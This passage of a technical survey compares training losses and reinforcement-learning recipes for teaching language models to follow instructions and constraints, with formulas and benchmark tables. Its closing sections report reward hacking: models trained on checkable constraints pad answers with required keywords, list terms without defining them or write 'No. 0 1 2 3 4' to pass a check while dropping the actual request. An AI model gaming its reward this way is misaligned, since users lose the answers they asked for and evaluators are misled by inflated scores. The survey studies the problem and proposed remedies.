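The fairest comparison is between the ordinary and flipped 3B models, which had the same data and number of training steps. The flipped model scored 4.8 points higher on one set and 3.2 points higher on the other. The 11B comparison is weaker because T0 had different training settings. At 3B, those settings alone seem to have lowered T0's score on the English tasks by about six points.

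The gains were larger when the answer words changed. Ye and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with 20 pairs of labels, such as "agree" and "disagree". Averaged over the pairs, flipped learning beat the ordinary loss by 8 to 16 points on three new tasks, and by 21 and 35 points on two tasks from the training data. This test resembles the Sokoban test with renamed moves but is easier, because the program supplies the permitted labels and the model only ranks them.

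That also limits the method to tasks with few possible answers. A program can try both answers to a yes-or-no question, but it can't try every way of writing a letter. Ye and colleagues later added free-text tasks to the training data, but tested the resulting model on multiple-choice questions.

### When the instruction says "not"

Adding "not" to a request changes its meaning but barely changes its wording. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) reports that models given a negated prompt tended to perform the original task. Instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. The gap between the models and 13-year-olds was about 31%.

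*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists. The researchers negated questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. On average across six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer.

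Unlikelihood training is an obvious remedy. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied it to BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words. A program negated sentences from Wikipedia, producing pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational soul". The model received both, with "soul" hidden in the second, and incurred the loss

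$$L = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(\text{soul} \mid \text{both sentences})\right)$$

On other examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and a penalty kept the model's predictions close to their original values. Across four sets of negated facts, BERT's top prediction was the forbidden word 3.9% of the time on average, down from 9.0%. Accuracy on the original facts barely changed.

This loss trains the model to avoid a word without specifying which word to use instead. After training, BERT completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Microsoft", which is reasonable. But its top choices for "Charles Nodier did not die in" were "vain", "error" and "doubt".

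Yoon and colleagues found the same weakness in a much newer model. They trained Gemma 3 12B on negated factual questions and tested it on five other sets of questions:

| Training | Changed its answer (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) | Variety of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |
| SFT | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
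| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |

Unlikelihood training and DPO made the model avoid the old answer, but the new one was often the wrong type, for example something other than a city when the question asked for a city. SFT with the next-token loss almost always kept the right type, but the model often repeated a few answers. A model that says "Paris" whenever a question about capitals contains "not" will be right when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when the question is about France. SFT seems to have led to this kind of error. When the original answer was also the model's most common reply to negated questions, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time after SFT, down from 34.2%.

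The last row is Yoon and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It uses raw scores from a frozen copy of the model for the original question $q$ and the negated question $q'$, and extends the change between them to make a training target:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z(q) + \beta\left[z(q') - z(q)\right], \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and that negation changes these to 7 and 6.5, so "Madrid" still scores higher. With $\beta = 1.71$, the targets become about 4.9 and 6.9, and "Paris" leads by 2. The method picks the smallest $\beta$ that gives an alternative the required lead, which is larger when the original answer was more certain. A second term in the loss protects the answers to ordinary questions.

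ALiT changed answers about as often as SFT did, while keeping more variety. The SFT result also shows that the ordinary loss can teach a model to react to "not", though it did not reliably teach the model which answer to exclude.

### Rewording and meaning are different tests

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, were concerned with the opposite problem, in which a model changes its answer because a user has reworded the same request. Their method, CoIN, adds a term to the next-token loss that acts on the model's internal representation $h$ of a whole example, taken at its last token:

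$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The matching example $h^+$ has the same input and answer but a paraphrased instruction, such as "Decide whether this is correct English" for "Is this sentence grammatical?" The contrasting examples $h_j^-$ have the same instruction but a different input and answer. Yan and colleagues had tried contrasting examples with instructions from different tasks, but the model already represented these so differently that training on them helped little.

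A model that ignores the instruction could do very well on this added term. If its representation depended only on the input and answer, paraphrasing the instruction would not change it, but a new input and answer would. The term therefore encourages robustness to rewording without requiring the model to be sensitive to the instruction's meaning.

The experiments tested only robustness as well. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 25 FLAN datasets with and without the added term, then tested it on familiar tasks with new instructions:

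| Instructions | Next-token loss (%) | CoIN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2 | 71.1 |
| Misspelled | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Words replaced | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| Random characters added | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9 | 69.4 |

CoIN helped in every row, but least on paraphrases, the one kind of variation it had trained on.

### Which instruction does this response fit?

Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) compares instructions directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, start with two similar instructions whose responses don't fit each other. For example, $I_1$ might ask for a summary in one sentence and $I_2$ for a summary in three, with matching responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. As in DPO, each combination gets a score that measures how far training has raised the response's probability above that of a frozen reference model:

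$$r_{ij} = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid I_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid I_i)}$$

The published loss has eight terms, but they simplify to

$$L_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the matching combinations gain probability relative to the mismatched ones. If neither the model nor the reference model uses the instruction, the four scores cancel and the loss is 0.693. If the reference model does use it correctly and the trained model doesn't, the loss is higher still.

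Zhang and colleagues trained on instructions with about four constraints each. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts that each model fully obeyed:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| DPO on other pairs | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| IOPO's pairs, comparing only instructions | 55.1 | 77.3 |
| IOPO's pairs, comparing only responses | 56.7 | 77.9 |
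| IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 |

IOPO beat DPO by about seven points on both models. The row that compares only responses is also DPO, but applied to IOPO's pairs, and this change of data accounts for 6.4 of the 6.7 points for Llama and 4.0 of the 7.2 for Qwen. Llama's remaining 0.3 points amount to about two prompts. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a good response to a slightly different instruction as the bad example, which any DPO user could do.

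One possible reason is that IOPO adds no comparison that DPO on both instructions lacks. Its terms can be grouped as $(r_{11} - r_{12}) + (r_{22} - r_{21})$, which compares two responses under each instruction, or as $(r_{11} - r_{21}) + (r_{22} - r_{12})$, which compares two instructions for each response, and the total is the same. IOPO only puts that total inside one logistic function instead of two.

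This can make IOPO penalize an error less than DPO does. Suppose training moves the model strongly toward the right response under $I_1$, for a difference of 5, and slightly toward the wrong one under $I_2$, for a difference of −1. The IOPO loss is 0.018, while the two DPO losses add up to 1.32. Even so, IOPO scored higher on IFEval, and Zhang and colleagues also found that it outperformed DPO and SFT when all three trained on the same number of tokens.

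### Training on mutual information

If the complaint is that the data carry too little mutual information between instruction and response, a loss can try to raise it directly. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, did this with a method called SAMI, which needs no human examples or preferences. A language model writes a set of principles and their opposites, such as "talk like a pirate". The model being trained then answers each query $x$ under $n$ different principles, giving response $y_j$ for principle $c_j$. Training maximizes

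$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_\theta(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_\theta(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right]$$

The first term compares different responses under one principle, and the second compares the probability of one response under different principles. The second term is zero if the model ignores the instruction. If a pirate-style summary is four times as probable under the pirate principle as under its opposite, the second term is ln(4 / 2.5), or 0.47.

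After three rounds, Mistral-7B followed the principles better than its base model in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. It also narrowly beat Mistral's official instruction-tuned version, winning 54% and 57% of comparisons. On summaries it lost to that version, winning 44–47%.

The most relevant test used Llama 3 70B, with fifteen principles for training and five held out. The trained model won 60% of comparisons against the base model on the familiar principles and 63% on the new ones. When it reasoned first, it won 68% and 67%. This is better evidence of sensitivity to meaning than CoIN's results, because the new principles required something different. But a base model is a weak point of comparison, and a win rate measured on 250 queries can easily be off by several points.

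SAMI is also fragile. Fränken and colleagues warn that training for too long can make the model produce "gibberish", and the last round for Mistral took only six gradient steps. The formula helps explain this, because it rewards a response for revealing which principle produced it, whether or not the response is good. The ratios can also rise while all the responses become less probable, as long as the probabilities of the mismatched responses fall faster.

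### Weighting the tokens that depend on the instruction

A comparison between instructions can also determine how much each response token counts. One natural measure of a token's dependence on the instruction is

$$d_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the letter, with the usual greeting as the default, $d_t$ would be about 2.3 for the first token and zero for the rest. The SFT weights that *PriFT* reviews come from probability or uncertainty under a single prompt, so they can't distinguish a token the instruction requires from one that is predictable anyway. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) computes a similar difference for whole responses, with and without the prompt, and uses it to adjust the settings of preference training.

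If the model ignores the instruction, $d_t$ is zero at every token, so using it as a weight cannot single out the tokens where the model most needs training. ALiT and SAMI have a related limitation. ALiT extends a change that negation already causes, and Fränken and colleagues say that SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between principles and behavior.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, put instruction-dependent weights into DPO. They split a complex instruction into its constraints, drop some of them at random and have the model answer both versions. The answer to the full instruction becomes the preferred response, and the answer to the reduced one becomes the rejected response. The weight of each rejected token is

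$$w_t = \min\left(2,\; \frac{\mathrm{Ent}_t(\text{reduced instruction})}{\mathrm{Ent}_t(\text{full instruction})}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}_t$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token. Preferred tokens get the inverse ratio, with the same cap. Suppose that the full instruction bans a greeting, leaving the model fairly sure how to begin, with an entropy of 0.5, while under the reduced instruction its entropy is 1.5. The ratio is 3, so a rejected "Dear" gets the maximum weight of 2. Entropy measures how certain the model is, however, not whether it favors the token in question, so the weight can also be high for a harmless token.

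Starting from existing instructions, MuSC raised the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct fully satisfied on CFBench, a test of complex instructions, from 24% to 30%. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 36% to 44%. Both models were trained with the new pairs and the new weights together, so these scores don't show how much the weights contributed.

*GAW-PO* (2026) illustrates what such weights can capture in preference training. The marker that opens a block of code gets a large weight in a rejected response that breaks an explicit instruction, but a small weight in another response where no such instruction applies. The example is hand-picked, and the weights depend on a comparison with the preferred response rather than a second instruction.

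*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a method whose aim sounds similar but which instead reduces the number of tokens used in training. It jointly chooses which prompt tokens to keep and which response tokens to train on. If the model trains on "x² = 9" in a response, for instance, the prompt should keep "x = 3". BRIDGE scores response tokens by whether learning them should help on a target task, then uses the model's attention to pass those scores back to the prompt tokens.

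On the MATH benchmark, choosing the two sets together beat choosing them separately by 0.34 percentage points when Llama-3.2-3B kept 90% of the tokens, and by 1.66 points when it kept 50%. Wu and colleagues also used IFEval as a target, but the scores don't specifically reward a response for changing with the instruction. Removing many tokens could even delete a word such as "not", although they don't report testing for this.

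### Comparing instructions without training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, make the comparison when the model answers and leave its parameters alone. At each position, a program runs the model with the real instruction and again with a distorted one, then picks the token with the highest value of

$$z_t - \epsilon\,\tilde{z}_t$$

where $z_t$ and $\tilde{z}_t$ are the raw scores from the two runs. Suppose that an instruction asks for "A" if a review is negative. The model scores "negative" at 5 and "A" at 4.5, but with the instruction removed the scores are 5 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the adjusted scores are 3.5 and 4.2, so "A" wins. With the instruction removed and $\epsilon = 1$, an ideal model would rank one-token answers exactly as flipped learning does.

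The best distortion was an instruction to always do the opposite of what the user asks. On 119 unseen tasks, it raised the average overlap with the reference responses from 41.1 to 42.2 for a 770-million-parameter model and from 48.1 to 49.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the instruction altogether worked almost as well. The gains varied by task, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score on word analogies fell from 43.3 to 34.6. The method runs the model twice for every token it generates, whereas changing the loss adds computation only during training.

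### Why developers rarely use these losses

Comparison losses haven't joined the standard training stages partly because they take more memory and time. Zhang and colleagues report that IOPO used four times as much memory as SFT and took 34 hours instead of 15, while DPO used twice as much memory as SFT and took 26 hours. But these demands can't be the whole explanation. *ENIGMA* (2025) reports that adding a SAMI-style term to RL at first made each step take about ten times as long, and that comparing examples already in the batch cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 times. The paper leaves the term's effect on the model's abilities to future work.

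A bigger obstacle is that a comparison loss needs pairs of instructions that call for different responses. Sokoban with fixed names had no such pairs, and once the names varied, the ordinary loss was enough. The IOPO results suggest that developers who make such pairs can often get much of the benefit from methods they already use.

Comparing instructions could still make learning more efficient when pairs are scarce or few tokens depend on the instruction, since it cancels out the tokens that don't. The experiments above don't settle this. A direct test would train one model with the next-token loss and another with a comparison loss on the same small set of paired instructions, then test both on prompts with a rule that wasn't in the training data.

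## What changes when the model's own answers are scored?

Ordinary preference optimisation also achieved most of IOPO's gain. Like RL, it trains the model on judgments of whole responses instead of requiring it to match a reference response.

The earlier film example shows why scoring the model's own answers might help. A model that never used a comma had more than twice the loss of one that nearly copied the reference but usually added a comma. A program that checks for commas would pass the first model every time and fail the second most of the time. Training on checks like this has nearly doubled some models' IFBench scores, but it has also produced models that meet the constraint while barely answering the request.

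### Learning from pairs

DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, needs a prompt $q$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *GAW-PO* gives the standard loss, which for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ (the frozen reference model) and $\sigma$ are as in IOPO, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change in log-probability affects the loss. At the start of training the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the bracket becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.474.

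The loss would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's by 7. DPO can therefore make the good response less likely, and *GAW-PO* notes that several teams have seen this, particularly when the two responses differ in only a few tokens. Pairs that teach a constraint often differ this little, as when two letters differ only in their greeting. The loss also pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected response, including the parts that were fine.

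Developers choose DPO's response pairs before training starts, and the responses often come from other models. DPO therefore isn't necessarily on-policy, whereas the RL methods described next train on answers the model has just written.

### One update with GRPO

The most common RL algorithm in this work is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, give the formula that turns rewards into "advantages":

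$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its spread. Training then raises the following objective, which *ImpRIF* (2026) uses for complex instructions:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{u_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)}{G\,T_i}\right],\qquad u_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)$$

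The length of answer $i$ in tokens is $T_i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the desired direction, clipping ensures that moving it further does not improve the objective, much as in Proximal SFT. The KL term penalizes divergence from a reference model.

Suppose that a prompt asks for a letter with no greeting. The model starts with "Dear" or "I", each with a probability of 0.5. It writes four letters, and a program that checks for a greeting gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. In the first step, the push on a token's raw score is $A(1-p)$ if the letter started with that token and $-Ap$ if it started with the other one:

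| Letter | First token | Reward | Advantage | Push on "Dear" | Push on "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Dear | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Dear | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | I | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

All four letters shift probability from "Dear" to "I". Ignoring the division by length, a step of size 0.2 lowers the raw score of "Dear" by 0.1 and raises that of "I" by 0.1, so the probability of "Dear" falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If all four letters share a closing line, two raise its probability and two lower it, and these changes roughly cancel out. The update therefore mostly affects what distinguishes the letters that follow the instruction from those that don't, even though nobody supplied a reference letter or marked the token that mattered.

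However, the method is crude within each letter. Hu and colleagues point out that every token shares the answer's advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the first letter is reinforced as much as its opening. Such errors should average out over many groups. Hu and colleagues' method weights tokens by their estimated effect on the reward, and it beat GRPO in all four of their settings, which tested general answer quality.

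If all four letters had scored 0, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. A model that obeys a constraint 5% of the time has a 19% chance of producing both successes and failures in four answers, and a 56% chance in 16. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *VERIF* for two models tuned with SFT, whose success rates on IFEval were more than 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one.

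### Training on constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin and colleagues took some of IFBench's constraints from users of language models, who told them what they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code, for example, would make no sense in a request for a summary.

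For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and kept them separate from IFBench. They added these and IFEval's 25 constraints to requests from the Tülu 3 tuning data, using a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints, so an answer that meets three of five still receives some reward.

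Training on up to five or six constraints at once gave better results than training on fewer, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. In one experiment, training prompts might set sentence limits between 20 and 40, while test prompts set them between 1 and 20. These models scored consistently lower on IFEval than models whose training range included the test range. A model that had fully learned to follow whatever number the prompt gave would have done equally well with either training range, so RL on a narrow set of rules can also leave a model dependent on the rules used in training.

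The results below are for Tülu 3 8B at different stages, and for a Qwen2.5-7B base model that went straight to constraint RL:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (school math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Tülu after DPO and constraint RL | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen base after constraint RL | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

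Constraint RL raised Tülu's IFBench score by 19 points, while Tülu's original RL stage had added about 3. The improvement was largest for constraints on individual words, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

The Qwen model did better on IFBench than Tülu, although its tuning included no example responses. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning it wrote before each answer. In Chu and colleagues' card game, RL on a base model had failed because the scoring program couldn't find an answer to reward. A program that counts words avoids this problem because it can score any text. However, the Qwen model almost never won an AlpacaEval comparison. Its reward covered only the constraints, not the other things an assistant needs to learn.

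IFBench scores have risen a great deal since the benchmark came out in 2025, when Claude 4 Sonnet and other leading models scored below 50%. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard, Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

### The same prompts for DPO and GRPO

Tülu's gain came from a new method and new data together. To compare methods alone, Pyatkin and colleagues gave DPO and GRPO the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. For the DPO pairs, they collected responses from five other models, preferring one that met every constraint and rejecting one that broke at least one:

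| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu after SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu after SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu after DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu after DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in both comparisons, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so those smaller gaps amount to about ten and four prompts. The evidence that RL is better than DPO is therefore much stronger for familiar constraints than for new ones.

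The best GRPO run in this matched experiment scored 30.6 on IFBench, well below the 44.6 that GRPO reached from the same starting model in the full recipe. The difference is probably due mainly to the prompts. A DPO pair needs a response that meets every constraint, and even the best of the five models produced one for only 26% of prompts. Of the prompts that models answered correctly, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. The experiment could use only the 31,751 prompts with a suitable pair, which tended to be the easy ones. GRPO doesn't need a correct response in advance, so it can also train on hard prompts, a practical advantage of RL that the comparison removed by using the same prompts for both methods.

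Pyatkin and colleagues also had no SFT arm. They could have used the responses that met every constraint as references for the next-token loss, but they didn't try this. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) compares RL with SFT for following constraints. RL brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 83.0 on IFEval, while SFT gave limited improvements and lowered some scores. This supports RL as a training recipe, but it is evidence against the next-token loss only if the SFT data were equally good.

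Other comparisons ranked the methods differently. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), DPO did worse than SFT on the same set of reworded instructions, possibly because many rejected responses had met some of the constraints. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested all three methods on a different skill, answering from a supplied passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO gave small gains, SFT moderate ones and DPO the largest.

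### Constraints that need a judge

A short program can check the length, format and keywords of an answer, but not whether a letter is kind. Peng and colleagues' VerIF therefore uses code for the first kind of constraint and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it decides, for the rest. Each gives 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

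The training data came from existing pairs of requests and responses. Another model listed constraints that each response already satisfied, and a script added length limits based on the response's actual length. This method rarely produces unrealistic requests. It yielded about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, nearly 78% of which were for the judge to check.

They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with several forms of the reward. The Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation:

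| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Judge only, for the constraints code can't check | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Rewarding the model only for constraints that code can check gave the weakest results on all three tests, and on CFBench it left the model worse than before training. Even on IFEval, where programs check every constraint, training only on the constraints scored by the judge worked slightly better. The full method outscored the finished Tülu 3 on IFEval, where Tülu 3 scored 79.7 after training on about 271,000 DPO pairs as well as RL. Tülu 3 stayed ahead on FollowBench, a test of varied constraints.

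Peng and colleagues needed eight H800 GPUs to run the judge, QwQ-32B, and waiting for its verdicts took about 80% of each training step. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts. It needed only one GPU, and the model trained with it still scored 80.0 on IFEval. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason before giving a verdict, lowered the IFEval score to 76.9.

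VerIF's judge gives a single verdict on all the constraints it checks. Checklist methods split the request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether each exam question has its keywords in brackets. *CM2* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, argues that such questions give more stable verdicts than an open-ended grade. Writing a checklist for one of its recorded tasks cost about 10 cents.

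*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using synthetic checklists for 130,000 instructions. The share of FollowBench prompts the model fully satisfied rose by 5.4% in relative terms, and its score on the separate requirements in InFoBench rose by 6.9%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general answers, also rose by 6.4%, so the gains in instruction following didn't reduce overall quality.

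In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the simplest reward is the fraction of checklist items that an answer meets. An answer that meets three of four items and another that meets only one would both fail a check that requires every item. Here they earn 0.75 and 0.25, and GRPO can learn from the difference. The paper notes that each verdict may be wrong and that partial credit can reward an incomplete answer. An answer that meets every formatting rule but omits what the user wanted to know could still earn 0.75.

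### Meeting the constraint and dropping the task

The table of Tülu scores shows another form of the same problem. Constraint RL lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval's requests have no added constraints, so the model had become worse at answering ordinary requests.

Pyatkin and colleagues print an extreme example of this. The prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required several keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model wrote the required keywords in bold over and over and never attempted the problem. A reward that checks only the constraints is no higher when the model also solves the problem.

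*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on IFTrain. After 180 steps, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median had fallen to 18 words, and some answers were just section headings with no text under them.

The best current models show signs of the same trade-off. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges rated how well models' IFBench answers dealt with the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 when it answered one request without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed IFBench's check but got a rating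 of 2.

Some constraints unavoidably lower quality, such as having to write a tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. The judges also rated each answer against the request alone, so they may have marked down oddities that the constraint required. But neither point explains the worst cases. One prompt asked for definitions of four musical terms, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After constraint RL, a model listed the four terms without defining any of them, although another version of the same model used the required marks and defined all four.

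To isolate the effect of training, Yoon and colleagues applied constraint RL to models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with the starting models. Quality fell in all five comparisons. The average drop was 2.05 points where the answer had gone from failing the check to passing it, and 1.26 points where the starting model had already passed. Difficult constraints can't easily explain the second drop, because the starting models had already met them with better answers.

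VerIF had less of this problem. Its version of Tülu improved from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval, and its math scores rose too. However, VerIF started from the SFT model, which had much more room to improve than the DPO model Pyatkin and colleagues used. The second model in the VerIF experiments slipped from 16.6 to 15.5.

### Putting the task back into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed adding a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If $V$ is the reward from the constraints and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

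$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets its only constraint has a $V$ of 1, so it earns 2 if the reward model scores it above 7 and 0.5 otherwise. With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, nearly as high as before RL. It scored 86.1 on IFEval but only 30 on IFBench, so it kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain. Some of that shortfall may come from the shorter training, which stopped after 1,100 steps.

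Goldstein and colleagues instead made the content of the answer part of what the model had to satisfy. Their prompts ask for a document with a given outline and attach requirements to each section. One section on ice hockey has to trace the championships' origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A judge model checks the content, which carries most of the reward, so an answer that only gets the format right earns very little. Qwen2.5-7B's scores, as percentages, were:

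| Test | Before RL | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (their own test) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (requirements written by experts) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (combined constraints) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The answers no longer collapsed, even when Goldstein and colleagues removed the outlines and wrote the prompts in the style of IFEval. But each training set mainly improved scores on the test that resembled it. On the two outside tests, training on LIFT-Train raised scores by less than a point, which is better than the small losses from IFTrain but isn't a general improvement in following instructions.

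Yoon and colleagues explain the missing part of the reward with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer. The checking program stands in for the first term, which covers whether the answer fits the constraint. Nothing in the reward stands in for the second term, which measures how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone. Constraint RL can therefore produce answers that meet the constraint but are unlikely replies to the request. Critics of the next-token loss describe roughly the reverse problem, in which a model can produce a likely answer but neglect the instruction.

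Adding the second term directly to the reward led Qwen3-1.7B to write long, repetitive answers, because repeated phrases are very predictable, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, therefore rewards likelihoods within a range. Before RL, the model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. CALIF calculates each answer's per-token likelihood given the request alone and uses these two values as the lower and upper limits. During RL, an answer that earns any reward from the checking program gets a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood is between the limits. It keeps its ordinary reward if its likelihood is below the range and gets no reward if it is above.

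The averages for the five models were:

| Training | Constraints met on IFBench (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept the quality and about 43% of the gain in following constraints. It also beat the starting models on 40 of 45 measures from three other instruction-following tests, while training with the constraint reward alone did so on 14. This suggests that much of the apparent gain on IFBench doesn't carry over to broader instructions.

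A KL penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's quality left the model meeting only 23.0% of constraints, compared with 22.2% before training. Adding a separate 30-billion-parameter judge to the reward worked better. With the judge, Tülu got a higher quality rating than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but met fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%).

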